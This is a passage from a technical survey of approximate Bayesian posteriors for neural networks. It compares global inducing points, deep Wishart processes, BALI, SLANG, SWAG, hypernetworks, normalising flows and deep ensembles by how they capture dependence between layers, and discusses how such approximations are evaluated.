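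This is harmless if the activations of real inputs lie close to the span of the inducing activations. If a tenth of an activation vector's squared length lies outside that span, each unit in the next layer keeps at least a tenth of its prior variance at that input, however much training data there is.

This limit probably explains why Ober and Aitchison gained so little from using more than 10 inducing points on their toy problem. The inputs are single numbers, so the activations of a 50-unit layer form a curve, and a few points on it span most of it. Activations for images and text vary far more, so the toy result doesn't show how many inducing points they need.

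Some of their other results suggest that 100 points can be too few. In deep Gaussian processes, local inducing points sometimes reached a higher ELBO than global ones on four regression datasets, including the large protein dataset. Ober and Aitchison attribute this to the small number of points and to the global method having far fewer parameters to adjust, which may make optimisation harder.

Modelling dependence between all layers did not always help neural networks either. On the ship-propulsion dataset, with a learned prior scale, the full method, which uses global inducing points in every layer, had an ELBO of 2.30 per training example. The hybrid, which uses mean-field layers below a global inducing top layer, reached 2.71. The full method also had a lower average test log likelihood (6.63) than the hybrid (7.50) and the mean-field network (6.99).

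### No shortcut from a trained network

The Laplace approximation takes a trained network's weights as its mean. A global inducing posterior can't use those weights directly, because each layer's mean comes from a regression. One could set the pseudo-outputs to the trained layer's outputs at the inducing inputs and give them a very high precision. If the layer's input width is n and the inducing inputs produce n linearly independent activation vectors, the regression would recover the trained weights. With fewer, it would recover only the part of the weights in the span of those vectors and leave the rest at the prior, so the sampled network would no longer match the trained one. The precisions would still need training before they described the posterior.

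According to Ober, Dutordoir and colleagues (2021) improved the performance of a deep Gaussian process by using the units of a trained ordinary network to initialise its inducing variables. Their method uses local inducing points, so its layers remain independent.

### The attempt on ResNet-18

Ober and Aitchison tried and failed to train a full global inducing posterior for ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They attribute the failure to the width of its layers and don't diagnose it further.

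The main CIFAR-10 experiments used a smaller network with 32 channels, or 288 numbers per patch. The widest layers of ResNet-18 have 512 channels, or 4,608 numbers per patch, so the covariance matrix is 16 times larger in each dimension and inverting it takes about 4,096 times as many operations. Replacing the n × n inversion with a k × k one does not help, because every position in every inducing image counts as a separate point, and 500 images of 32 × 32 pixels supply 512,000 patches.

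The hybrid reached 92.41% accuracy and a test log likelihood of −0.24, compared with 87.52% and −0.39 for a mean-field posterior over the whole network.

The experiment is hard to interpret because both networks used data augmentation (random flips and crops) and tempering, which here means reducing the KL term by a factor of 20. Tempering changes the target from the posterior to a distribution proportional to p(w)·p(D|w)²⁰, as if every training example had appeared 20 times. In the two-weight network with w1 = 1, it would shrink the standard deviation of w2 from 0.10 to 0.02. The objective is also no longer a lower bound on the log evidence.

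The networks differed in batch normalisation as well as in their top layers. The hybrid used a form of it with statistics from the inducing images. The mean-field network had none, because Ober and Aitchison found batch normalisation hard to interpret in a Bayesian way. Normalisation often improves the training of residual networks, so the link between the top layer and the rest may not explain the whole gap of almost five percentage points.

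### Gram matrices instead of features

Deep Wishart processes address the symmetries in deep Gaussian processes whose kernels depend only on the distance between inputs. Rotating a hidden layer's outputs does not change the distances between them, so the true posterior gives every rotation the same density. Global inducing points handle rotations of the activations that enter a layer, but Ober shows that rotating the layer's outputs changes their density under the approximation. Rotation leaves a Gaussian density unchanged only if the Gaussian's mean is zero, and a layer with zero mean has learned no particular features.

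The remedy is to model each layer's Gram matrix instead of its features. Let F hold a layer's outputs, with one row per input and one column for each of its ν units. The Gram matrix G = FFᵀ/ν holds the inner products between rows. Rotating the features, reordering the units or flipping their signs replaces F with FQ, where QQᵀ is the identity, so G doesn't change. The next layer depends only on distances between rows of F, which can be computed from G because the average squared difference between rows i and j is G_ii − 2G_ij + G_jj. The model can therefore pass Gram matrices from layer to layer and produce features only at the output.

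Under the prior, νG is a sum of ν outer products of Gaussian vectors, so it has a Wishart distribution. A Wishart makes a poor approximate posterior because, when ν is fixed, its mean determines its variance. *Deep kernel processes* (2020) avoided the problem by switching to a model based on the inverse Wishart distribution, with a global inducing posterior at the output layer.

Ober and Aitchison, in *A variational approximate posterior for the deep Wishart process* (2021), kept the original model and built a more flexible distribution. A standard Wishart matrix equals TTᵀ, where T is lower triangular, its squared diagonal entries have gamma distributions and the entries below the diagonal are standard normal. Their generalised Wishart gives each of these entries its own learned parameters. The layers remain dependent because each layer's scale matrix is a mixture,

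(1 − q)·K(G)/ν + q·VVᵀ,

where G comes from the layer below, K(G) is the kernel matrix computed from it, and V and q are learned. As q approaches 1, the dependence disappears.

In the two-weight network with one input at x = 1, the first layer's Gram matrix is w1², which is the same on both ridges. The second layer is exact in every row below.

| Distribution for the first layer | ELBO |
| --- | --- |
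| Gaussian over w1 | −2.89 |
| Wishart over w1² | −4.80 |
| Generalised Wishart over w1² | −2.07 |
| Exact posterior | −2.00 |

A Wishart over w1² is equivalent to a Gaussian over w1 centred on zero, which explains its low ELBO. The generalised Wishart reduces to a gamma distribution with two free parameters. It gains ln 2 nats by covering both ridges and another 0.13 nats by matching the skew, which a Gaussian cannot do.

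A general theorem gives some support to the same conclusion. Because the Gram matrices G are a function of the features F, converting a distribution over F into one over G can lower its KL divergence from the posterior but cannot raise it. However, this guarantee covers only the converted distribution, not the generalised Wishart, which is a separate family.

The 2021 results were mixed. *An Improved Variational Approximate Posterior for the Deep Wishart Process* (Ober, Anson and colleagues, 2023) made the family more flexible by multiplying T by a learned matrix that mixes its rows. It compared five-layer models with a deep Gaussian process that had an equivalent prior and used global inducing points. The table gives the ELBO per training example.

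| Dataset | Global inducing points | Generalised Wishart | With row mixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yacht (308 examples) | 1.46 | 1.59 | 1.79 |
| Boston housing (506) | −0.45 | −0.37 | −0.36 |
| Ship propulsion | 3.92 | 3.59 | 3.97 |
| Protein (45,730) | −1.00 | −1.01 | −1.00 |

All three methods link the layers, so their differences come from symmetry and the flexibility of each layer's distribution. On the yacht data, flexibility contributed more. Switching to Gram matrices added 0.13, and row mixing, which does not address symmetry any further, added 0.20. Average test log likelihood also rose, from −0.73 with global inducing points to −0.22 with row mixing. On the protein data there was no gain. Ober and Aitchison saw the same pattern in 2021 and suggested that accurate uncertainty matters less when data is plentiful.

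Gram matrices also reduce computation. A deep Gaussian process samples one function per unit, whereas a deep Wishart process samples one matrix per layer, so the computation for a layer does not grow with its width in the same way. In the 2023 experiments, an epoch on the Boston data took 0.37 seconds with row mixing and 1.29 seconds with global inducing points.

Deep Wishart processes are hard to extend to larger models because they support a limited range of architectures. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, would require a non-central Wishart distribution, whose density takes too long to compute during training. Ober and Aitchison left convolutional layers to future work, and the layers in these experiments were only as wide as the number of input features. The method is also hard to apply to an ordinary neural network, whose covariance matrices usually have low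 rank. Ober adds that the next covariance may not be computable from the Gram matrix alone. Deep Wishart processes therefore solve the symmetry problem for a related model but do not solve the ResNet-18 problem.

### Layerwise regression without the dependence

Kurle, Klushyn and Herbrich (2024), in *BALI*, kept the regression at each layer and gave up the links between layers. They argue that global inducing points are practical only in small numbers, because every sample from the posterior requires passing all of them through the network. BALI (Bayesian layerwise inference) uses the training data instead. Each training step does the following:

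1. Sample a weight matrix for every layer from the current posterior and pass a batch of data through the network.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to each layer's outputs.
3. Move the outputs a short distance along the gradient and use the result as that layer's regression targets.
4. Update running averages of the regression statistics XᵀX, XᵀY and YᵀY, where X holds the layer's inputs and Y its targets, so that older batches gradually lose influence.
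5. Compute each layer's new posterior from its averages.

For regression tasks, the last layer uses the real targets.

BALI's running averages remove the dependence between layers. In the two-weight network, with the noise and prior variances fixed at their usual values, a global inducing posterior can give w2 a precision of 1 + 100·w1², where w1 is the value just sampled. BALI uses an average over many samples, so the precision settles at 1 + 100·E[w1²]. The mean of w2 changes in the same way, with E[w1] in place of w1. These are the formulas for the best w2 distribution that is independent of w1.

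Kurle and colleagues tested BALI on standard regression datasets using networks with one hidden layer. The table below compares its root-mean-square test error with that of noisy KFAC, which also treats layers as independent. The last column gives Ober and Aitchison's results for global inducing points with standard normal priors. Their networks had two hidden layers and they may have split the data differently, so small differences between that column and the others mean little.

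| Dataset | BALI | Noisy KFAC | Global inducing points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yacht | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Concrete | 4.43 | 5.02 | 5.39 |
| Energy | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Red wine | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Power plant | 3.88 | 3.89 | 3.96 |
| Protein | 4.13 | 4.10 | 4.14 |

BALI clearly beat noisy KFAC on the yacht and concrete datasets and did worse on red wine. Neither method models dependence between layers, so the gains must come from other parts of BALI, such as its targets or its treatment of the noise. The comparison with global inducing points gives no evidence that accurate mean predictions on these datasets need dependence between layers.

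The classification experiments used two hidden layers of 256 units and compared BALI with dropout, which averages predictions over networks with randomly disabled units. Accuracy was similar on all five datasets, and BALI had the lower calibration error on most of them. For networks trained on MNIST digits, the probability that the prediction for a random clothing image was more uncertain than the prediction for a random digit was 0.99 with BALI and 0.95 with dropout. With the roles of the datasets reversed, it was 0.93 with BALI and 0.94 with dropout.

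In BALI's most informative result, Kurle and colleagues fitted a network with three hidden layers of 256 tanh units to 32 synthetic data points in two separate regions. The predictions followed the data closely and became less certain away from them. Coker and colleagues' theorem about wide networks that ignore the data does not apply to BALI, because the theorem concerns the posterior with the highest ELBO and BALI does not maximise the ELBO. The underfitting of wide networks therefore comes from combining independent layers with the ELBO, not from independent layers alone.

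This weakens the case that good predictions require cross-layer dependence, but only for small networks. In the chain of weights, the harm from dropping the dependence between layers grew with depth. BALI's benchmarks used one or two hidden layers, where that harm should be small. Its main tables have no global inducing baseline. BALI also does not optimise the ELBO, so it gives no bound for comparing models or choosing a prior.

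BALI also inverts a matrix for every layer, so its computation still grows with the cube of the width. This cubic growth therefore comes from the regression rather than from the dependence between layers. Dependence adds further computation because each new sample of the lower layers requires a new inversion, whereas BALI can reuse one inversion for many samples. Kurle and colleagues tested BALI only on small, fully connected networks and found it sensitive to its settings.

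### Towards wider networks

For fully connected layers with fewer inducing points than inputs, there is a way to sample the weights without ever forming an n × n matrix. Draw w₀ from the prior and noise ε with covariance Λ⁻¹, and set

w = w₀ + α²Zᵀ(α²ZZᵀ + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹(v − Zw₀ − ε).

This has exactly the distribution in the global inducing formulas, and the only inverse is k × k. It solves the problem of width but not of too few points. In a transformer, each inducing input would be a sequence with one row of activations per token, so k would soon exceed the width, as it does with image patches.

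Recent methods for large models apply related ideas to one weight matrix at a time. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) introduces a small inducing matrix U for each weight matrix W. It learns a Gaussian distribution over U, and W is Gaussian given U. It applies this to the factors of low-rank adapters in language models. A global inducing posterior creates dependence between layers by passing its inducing inputs through the sampled layers below. Bayesian-LoRA has no such step, because U summarises a weight matrix rather than a set of inputs.

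*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) writes each weight matrix as W = ABᵀ and learns distributions over the two thin factors. Weights in the same matrix are correlated because they share entries of A and B. The resulting distribution over W is called singular because all its probability lies on low-rank matrices, which have zero volume in the space of all matrices. Its KL divergence to an ordinary Gaussian prior on W is infinite, so the prior has to be on A and B instead. The factorisation does not itself create dependence between layers.

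Low-rank adapters could suit the global construction better than full layers. In an adapter of rank 8, the matrix B takes only eight inputs, so a regression for B given the sampled A would require inverting only an 8 × 8 matrix. The distribution over A could be simpler, as in the ResNet-18 hybrid. This would capture the dependence between A and B that KFAC ignores, with very little computation per adapter. Capturing dependence between one adapter and the next would still require passing inducing sequences through the whole model.

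## Other approximations that tie the layers together

Global inducing points create dependence between layers by passing inputs through the sampled weights. Other methods model all the weights with a single correlated Gaussian, generate them from shared random numbers, or use a prior that links the layers. Deep ensembles also link the layers, because each member is a complete network.

### One Gaussian over all the weights

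A single shared direction in the covariance matrix is enough to correlate every layer with every other. A sample of the P weights is then

w = m + s ∘ ε + u·z,

where ε is independent noise for each weight, ∘ multiplies entry by entry, and z is one standard normal number that all the weights share. The covariance between two different weights i and j is u_i·u_j, so any two layers in which u has nonzero entries are dependent. The covariance takes only 2P numbers to store. In the two-weight network, u = (0.204, −0.204) and s = 0.07 for both weights reproduce the best correlated Gaussian.

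One shared direction in the covariance matrix can't do the same for a chain of three weights. If one weight grows, the others tend to shrink, so all three covariances should be negative. But if u₁u₂ and u₁u₃ are both negative, u₂ and u₃ have the same sign and u₂u₃ is positive. A chain of L weights needs at least L − 1 shared directions in its covariance matrix to make every pairwise covariance negative, but one direction in the precision matrix is enough for any L. The GGN precision of the chain is roughly the identity plus 100 in every entry, which is a diagonal matrix plus one direction, and its inverse has a negative entry for every pair of layers.

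Mishkin, Nielsen and colleagues (2018), in *SLANG*, put the shared directions in the precision matrix, which they write as UUᵀ + D. U has k columns and D is diagonal. Each training step does the following:

1. Sample weights from the current Gaussian and compute a separate gradient of the log likelihood for each example in the batch.
2. Add the outer products of these gradients, and the prior's precision, to a running average of the precision matrix.
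3. Keep the k leading eigenvectors of the part that is not diagonal, and adjust D so that the diagonal of the precision matrix stays the same.
4. Update the mean using the new covariance.

The memory and computation SLANG needs grow in proportion to P, although it must hold one gradient the size of the network for every example in the batch. Low-rank Laplace approximations store a similar amount but measure the curvature at a single trained solution. SLANG measures it at sampled weights, so a bend in a ridge of the posterior affects the spread of the Gaussian, even though the Gaussian cannot bend to follow the ridge.

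SLANG should do badly when the data constrain many more than k combinations of weights. Because step 3 preserves the diagonal, SLANG treats any constraint outside the k directions as a diagonal approximation would, making each weight too certain and the prediction too uncertain. SLANG also uses squared gradients to approximate the curvature. At the MAP estimate of the two-weight network, these give entries of about 1, compared with 99 in the GGN, because the prediction error is small. Sampled weights fit the data less closely, which offsets much of this error, but Mishkin and colleagues say it is unclear whether the approximation is always accurate.

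The best full Gaussian is computable for logistic regression, so SLANG's covariance can be checked against it directly. When classifying handwritten 3s and 5s, SLANG with one shared direction had a divergence from that Gaussian about 79% lower than the mean-field solution's, and with ten directions it was 94% lower. Logistic regression has only one layer, though, so this check cannot test dependence between layers. For networks with one hidden layer, SLANG with one direction had a lower test error than mean-field inference on most of eight regression datasets, including 0.64 against 0.97 on the energy data. Its test log likelihood on the yacht data was worse, at −1.88 against −1.56. These network experiments do not separate the effect of correlations between layers from that of correlations within them.

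### Reading the covariance from the path of training

Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, obtain the shared directions from ordinary training. Their method, SWAG, produced some of the ImageNet results that Farquhar and colleagues collected. It continues training a trained network at a high, constant learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around the solution. The average of the weights becomes the Gaussian's mean, and a running average of their squares gives each weight's variance. Each of the last K snapshots of the weights gives one direction, which is its difference from the running mean. The final covariance is the average of the diagonal matrix of variances and the sample covariance of the K directions.

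Each direction includes the weights of all the layers, so SWAG can capture correlations between them. It stores K + 2 vectors of length P, and the computation needed to draw a sample is proportional to K·P. In a comparison in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, SWAG stored 208 million numbers for a transformer with 9.9 million weights.

The averaging step weakens the dependence between layers. If the K snapshots have the same variances as the whole run, averaging leaves each variance unchanged and halves every covariance, so no correlation can exceed one half in absolute value. Applying this step to the best correlated Gaussian for the two-weight network would raise the standard deviation of the prediction at x = 1 from 0.12 to 0.24.

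Training can also move in the wrong directions. If the two-weight network starts with equal weights, gradient descent changes both by the same amount at every step, whatever the data. SWAG would record a correlation of +1 and halve it to +0.5, whereas the correlation within the ridge is about −0.85. Larger networks have more varied gradients, and Maddox and colleagues found that SWAG closely matched the shape of the posterior along its leading directions in a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100. They checked only directions that training had explored around one solution. SWAG was motivated by a theory that treats the path of training as samples from the posterior, and they also show that deep networks violate the theory's assumptions.

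### Low rank within each layer

A low-rank method captures dependence between layers only if the layers share its low-rank directions. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* gives each weight matrix W = ABᵀ its own pair of thin factors and uses a posterior that is a product over layers, so weights in different layers are independent.

As in a low-rank adapter, multiplying A by a constant and dividing B by the same constant leaves W unchanged. The two factors are therefore dependent in the exact posterior, but the approximation treats them as independent.

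The low-rank posterior can still improve on mean-field inference. For a transformer that classifies film reviews, it had 1.5 million parameters and 80.6% accuracy, compared with 19.8 million and 75.2% for mean-field. On a dataset of intensive-care patients, its test loss was worse (0.433 against 0.401), but it was better at recognising newborns as unlike the adults in the training data. The probability that a random newborn received a higher uncertainty than a random adult was 0.80, against 0.77 for mean-field. Neither posterior captures dependence between layers, so such dependence cannot explain these gains.

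### Weights generated from shared random numbers

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. Given a random vector z as input, it defines a distribution over those weights. If the same z generates the weights of every layer, the layers can depend on one another in any way the hypernetwork can express, including along a curved ridge.

This approach is limited by the size of the hypernetwork, which needs 100P parameters to output P weights if its last hidden layer has 100 units. In 2017, Krueger and colleagues reduced the output to one scale factor per hidden unit and learned single values for the remaining parameters. In the same year, Louizos and Welling introduced multiplicative normalising flows, which multiply each layer's weights by a separate random vector. This allows flexible correlations within a layer but makes the layers independent.

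Another design gives each unit a short random code. A small shared network produces each weight from the codes of the two units that the weight connects. Karaletsos and Bui describe this 2018 method as a structured hypernetwork in *Hierarchical Gaussian Process Priors for Bayesian Neural Network Weights*. For a layer with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and two-dimensional codes, the posterior over the codes has 8,000 parameters, compared with two million for a mean-field posterior over the weights. A hidden unit's code affects both its incoming and outgoing weights, so the weights of neighbouring layers are dependent. Layers two apart have no units in common, so their weights are independent if the codes are independent.

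The KL divergence from the prior is difficult to estimate for most hypernetworks, because it requires the density q(w) at the sampled weights. If the hypernetwork adds noise to its output, this density is

q(w) = ∫ q(w|z) q(z) dz,

an average over every z that could have produced w. When the noise is small, almost any other z gives w a density close to zero, so an estimate from a few random draws is usually far too low. Removing the noise does not help. If z has fewer dimensions than w, all the probability lies on a surface of zero volume and the KL divergence is infinite.

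The usual remedy is to learn a second distribution, r(z|w), that infers z from the weights. Training then replaces the KL divergence with

E_q[ log q(w|z) + log q(z) − log r(z|w) − log p(w) ].

This is never smaller than the true KL divergence, so the objective is still a lower bound on the log evidence. The excess is the average KL divergence of q(z|w) from r(z|w), so a poor r makes the bound looser. A global inducing posterior avoids this excess because its density is a product of Gaussians that the algorithm has already computed.

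Normalising flows avoid it by making the transformation invertible. They start with a random vector w₀ of the same length as w, pass it through a series of invertible steps, and compute the density as

q(w) = q₀(w₀) / |det J|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of w with respect to w₀. A general P × P determinant takes about P³ operations, so practical flows use steps whose determinants are easy to compute.

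Another approximation for the two-weight network draws a and b from independent Gaussians and sets w1 = exp(b + a) and w2 = exp(b − a). The product w1·w2 is exp(2b), so b alone determines the prediction, and changing a moves the weights along the ridge. The Jacobian determinant of the map from (a, b) to (w1, w2) has absolute value 2·w1·w2. With the best means and variances for a and b, the ELBO is −2.71, compared with −2.89 for global inducing points and a maximum of −2.69 for any distribution on one ridge. Each weight has a standard deviation of 0.48, as in the true posterior.

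This flow does so well because its formula already contains the shape of the ridge, which a general flow would have to learn. Separate modes are harder to fit because a continuous, invertible transformation cannot split a Gaussian into disconnected pieces. A flow that covers both ridges must therefore leave some probability between them.

*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) applied flows of up to 30 steps to networks for images, text and molecules. To keep the problem small, it transformed only a last-layer Laplace posterior and kept the other layers fixed, so its flows cannot represent dependence between layers.

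### A prior that links the layers

Karaletsos and Bui keep the unit codes but replace the small shared network with a random function drawn from a Gaussian process. The function takes the codes of two units and returns the weight between them. Weights with similar pairs of codes therefore have similar values, even if they are in different layers, so the layers are already dependent in the prior.

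The approximate posterior has an independent Gaussian for each code and a joint Gaussian over 50 inducing weights, each of which is the function's value at a learned pair of codes. The whole network shares one function, so the inducing weights can link all the layers, even those with no units in common.

The approximation and the prior use the same distribution for the weights given the codes and the function, so this distribution cancels out of the KL term. This leaves one KL divergence for the codes and one for the inducing weights, and both have closed forms because all the distributions are Gaussian.

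Sampling the weights is harder, since their joint covariance given the codes has P² entries. Karaletsos and Bui found this feasible for networks of up to a few thousand weights. For larger networks, they sample the codes and inducing weights, then treat the remaining variation as independent across weights. The shared samples still correlate the weights, and in their experiments this approximation was competitive with the full covariance.

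Their usual kernel is always positive, so, given the codes, the prior correlates all weights positively. The trade-off that the data create along a ridge is a negative correlation, which has to come from the learned codes or inducing weights. With only 50 inducing weights, the posterior may also be unable to represent many separate trade-offs. Ober and Aitchison distinguish this method from their own because it changes the model, whereas theirs keeps an independent prior and introduces the dependence only in the posterior. A higher ELBO under the linked prior could therefore reflect a better model rather than a better approximation.

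### Joint posteriors for deep Gaussian processes

When the data have little noise, an approximation with independent layers must make every layer of a deep Gaussian process almost deterministic. Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues measured this on a small two-layer problem. At one test input, the standard deviation of the first layer's function was about 0.001 with independent layers, 0.007 with a joint Gaussian over all the inducing outputs, and 0.047 with coupled inducing points, where each layer's inducing outputs are the next layer's inducing inputs. The ELBO was 13.4 with independent layers and 36.3 with coupled points. The difference matters when each layer has its own meaning, as in a model of a heartbeat recording where one layer warps time and the other describes the signal. The posterior with dependent layers included many plausible pairs of warp and signal, while the one with independent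 layers concentrated on a single pair.

The computation for coupled points is proportional to LNM³, where L is the number of layers, N the number of data points and M the number of inducing points. The method would break down if applied directly to the two-weight network. The inducing outputs there are U₁ = w1 and U₂ = w2·w1, and they have independent Gaussian distributions, so w2 = U₂/w1 becomes very large when w1 is close to zero. The KL term contains the average of 1/w1², which is infinite for any Gaussian, so the ELBO is minus infinity. Common Gaussian process kernels avoid this failure because their prior variance does not shrink to zero with the input.

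Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues also proposed a less computationally demanding joint Gaussian in which each layer's inducing outputs depend directly only on those of the layer below. Its storage grows linearly with depth, and distant layers remain dependent through the ones between them.

In *Beyond the Mean-Field*, Lindinger, Reeb and colleagues (2020) used a joint Gaussian with no such restriction. They proved that one can integrate out all the inducing outputs exactly, one layer at a time, and sample only the function values at each data point. This makes the gradients less noisy than sampling the inducing outputs would, but the many local optima made training fragile with standard optimisers.

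Lindinger and colleagues examined the fitted covariance and found that most of the large entries between layers linked functions in the same position in different hidden layers, or linked a hidden function to the output. They kept only these entries in a sparser version, which they call "stripes-and-arrow". The table describes a model with two hidden layers of five functions each, one output function and 128 inducing points per layer.

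| Posterior | Entries in the covariance | Time per training step, relative to independent functions | Growth in computation with depth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent functions | 180,000 | 1 | Linear |
| Stripes-and-arrow | 510,000 | About 2 | Cubic |
| Full joint Gaussian | 2.0 million | About 6 | Cubic |

The sparser version is therefore faster in shallow models, but its computation still grows cubically with depth, whereas computation for global inducing points grows linearly. A joint Gaussian also cannot match a posterior that lies along a curved ridge. In the two-weight network, with an inducing input of 1 at each layer, the inducing outputs are the weights themselves, so the ELBO cannot exceed −3.27, the value for the best correlated Gaussian.

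Lindinger and colleagues tested the sparser version on eight regression datasets. With random test points, it performed about as well as the independent posterior. When the test points lay far from the training data, it gave a higher likelihood than the independent posterior to significantly more than half of them on five datasets, and to significantly fewer than half on one. This suggests that the links between layers matter more for extrapolation, though the researchers could not explain why. Deep Wishart processes also link the layers, but through Gram matrices rather than inducing outputs.

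### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble trains K networks from different random starting points and averages their predictions. Jordahn and colleagues describe it as an approximate posterior that gives probability 1/K to each trained network. The layers are completely dependent, because the first layer's weights determine which network it is and therefore the weights of all the other layers. Storage and total training time are K times those of one network, though the networks can train in parallel.

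In the two-weight network, every ensemble member ends at one of the two peaks, ±(0.995, 0.995). An ensemble that contains both peaks has a correlation of +1 between the weights, compared with +0.70 in the true posterior. All members predict 0.99 at x = 1, so the ensemble's standard deviation there is 0 instead of 0.10. Adding members does not help, because none ends elsewhere on the ridge. The ensemble also has no usable ELBO, since the KL divergence of a set of points from a Gaussian prior is infinite.

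The missing width may have contributed to a result in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*. In forecasts of air pollution in Beijing, the prediction intervals of a five-member ensemble contained only 31% of the observed values, compared with 79% for the low-rank posterior. But part of that gap may reflect how the intervals account for measurement noise.

An obvious improvement is to replace each point with a small distribution. Jordahn and colleagues tested this on two image datasets, one of film reviews and one of molecules. They trained each type of network 30 times and combined the trained networks into ensembles of up to 20. The table gives each method's average rank by test log likelihood, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

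| Distribution around each member | 1 network | 5 networks | 20 networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| None, using SWAG's mean weights | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Last-layer flow | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

Comparing SWAG with its own mean isolates the effect of the spread it adds around that mean. The spread helped a single network considerably but made ensembles of 20 slightly worse. SWAG is the only method in the table whose added spread can correlate the layers, so this advantage disappeared in large ensembles. Perhaps the predictions of 20 separate solutions already vary enough, and more variation around each solution makes them underconfident. The experiment does not show whether a more accurate local distribution would have the same effect, because SWAG takes its directions from the training path, which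 may not follow the ridge.

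## What the measurements show

Good predictions do not prove that an approximation to the posterior is accurate. A deep ensemble, for example, can predict well even though its handful of points describes the posterior poorly. Researchers evaluate approximations by comparing their predictions with those of HMC, comparing the ELBO with the log marginal likelihood, and scoring predictions on test data. These measures can rank the same methods differently.

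### What each measure can detect

Comparing an approximation with HMC comes closest to comparing it directly with the posterior, provided both methods use the same network, prior and noise. However, Ober warns that it is very difficult to tell whether an HMC chain has converged, and there is no straightforward way to compare models using HMC.

For a fixed model, the difference between two methods' ELBOs equals the difference between their KL divergences from the posterior, even when the marginal likelihood is unknown. This doesn't hold if the prior or the network changes, because the marginal likelihood then changes too. The KL divergence also counts errors that don't affect predictions. For example, covering only one of the two mirror-image ridges in the two-weight network adds ln 2 nats.

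Test accuracy and test log likelihood measure what users care about, but they depend on both the model and the approximation. We can expect the exact posterior to predict best only if the model is right. In the two-weight network, where the assumed noise has standard deviation 0.1, a new observation at x = 1 has a variance of about 0.02 under the exact posterior, half of it from the noise, and about 0.03 under the best independent Gaussians. The table shows the expected test log likelihood when the new observation is really 1 plus noise, both if the assumed noise is correct and if it is too small.

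| True standard deviation of the noise | Exact posterior | Independent Gaussians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | −1.21 | −0.67 |

With the larger noise, the worse approximation predicts better, because its extra spread partly makes up for noise that the model leaves out.

The marginal likelihood and the test score also measure different things. By the chain rule, the log marginal likelihood, log p(D), is the sum of the log probabilities of each observation given the ones before it. The early terms depend heavily on the prior, whereas the test score measures only predictions made after seeing all the training data. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) adds that choosing a model's settings by maximising the ELBO can overfit, as can maximising the marginal likelihood. In *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities*,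 Wei and Lau (2023) use singular learning theory to explain why the ELBO and the test log likelihood often disagree.

### Uncertainty between clusters of data

In *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) compared variational and Laplace approximations with HMC on a noisy sine wave observed in two separate clusters. The network had one hidden layer of 50 tanh units, and the Laplace approximation used the full GGN, including its cross-layer blocks.

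HMC and linearised Laplace were confident near the data clusters and less certain between them. Mean-field error bars were about as narrow between the clusters as near them. A variational Gaussian with a full covariance was less certain between the clusters, but slightly underconfident near the data. Foong and colleagues left sampled Laplace out of the plot because its fit was so poor that the error bars filled the figure.

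They then built a harder version of the standard regression benchmarks from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets. For each input variable, they sorted the examples by that variable, trained on the outer two thirds and tested on the middle third. On the energy and ship-propulsion datasets, the average test log likelihood of a single trained network was dozens or hundreds of nats below that of linearised Laplace, and mean-field inference did about as badly. Linearised Laplace was the only method that did well on ordinary random splits and had no catastrophic result on the new ones. The comparison is not perfectly even, since the Laplace networks used only tanh units because ReLU units caused problems with linearisation.

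A control experiment in the same paper shows that this kind of uncertainty doesn't require dependence between layers. Foong and colleagues trained the hidden layer by maximum likelihood, fixed it, and fitted the output weights by exact Bayesian linear regression. The predictions became less certain between the clusters, even though only the output layer was random. They also proved that this increase in uncertainty cannot occur if the output weights are independent and the fixed hidden layer uses ReLU.

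Ober and Aitchison ran a similar test on 40 points from the curve y = x³, with added noise of standard deviation 3. The inputs lay between −4 and −2 or between 2 and 4. Their networks had two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, and the inducing point methods used 100 points per layer. Of the variational methods, global inducing points came closest to HMC, with good uncertainty estimates in the gap between −2 and 2. Mean-field inference and local inducing points fitted the data but gave unreasonable error bars.

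Ober and Aitchison attribute the failure to the missing correlations between layers, but the control experiment suggests a narrower explanation. A local inducing posterior could also widen the error bars in the gap by fixing the lower layers almost completely and putting a full regression on top. However, the KL term in the ELBO heavily penalizes nearly fixed weights, so training may reach a different solution. Modeling dependence between layers lets the lower weights stay uncertain while the output weights adjust to them. On this reading, cross-layer dependence makes good error bars compatible with a high ELBO, but other methods can produce good error bars without it.

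### Adding layers that the task does not need

Deep linear networks, which have no activation functions, offer a cleaner test. They compute a linear function at any depth, so extra layers make the posterior harder to approximate without adding any functions that the task requires. Ober and Aitchison generated 1,000 training examples from a linear model with five inputs, one output and a noise variance of 0.1. They used the evidence under the true data-generating process as an upper limit, since no other model can give the data a higher log probability on average.

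The ELBO fell rapidly with depth and width for mean-field inference and local inducing points. With global inducing points at the last layer, it fell much more slowly with depth and improved with width. Local inducing points can capture correlations among the weights feeding into each unit, so modelling correlations within a layer was not enough to prevent the decline.

The most informative version of the experiment drew all the lower layers at random from the prior and fitted only the top one. At widths of 50 and 250, its ELBO was indistinguishable from the full method's. This makes sense because 50 random linear combinations of five inputs almost certainly preserve all the information in the inputs, so the top layer can recover any linear function of them. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for making the top layer depend on the layers below it, but not for making the lower layers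 depend on one another.

A more flexible approximating family does not guarantee a better fit. At width 250, the hybrid with mean-field lower layers did worse than the version with random lower layers, even though the hybrid can represent that version exactly. Ober and Aitchison attribute this to the optimiser.

### How tight the ELBO is

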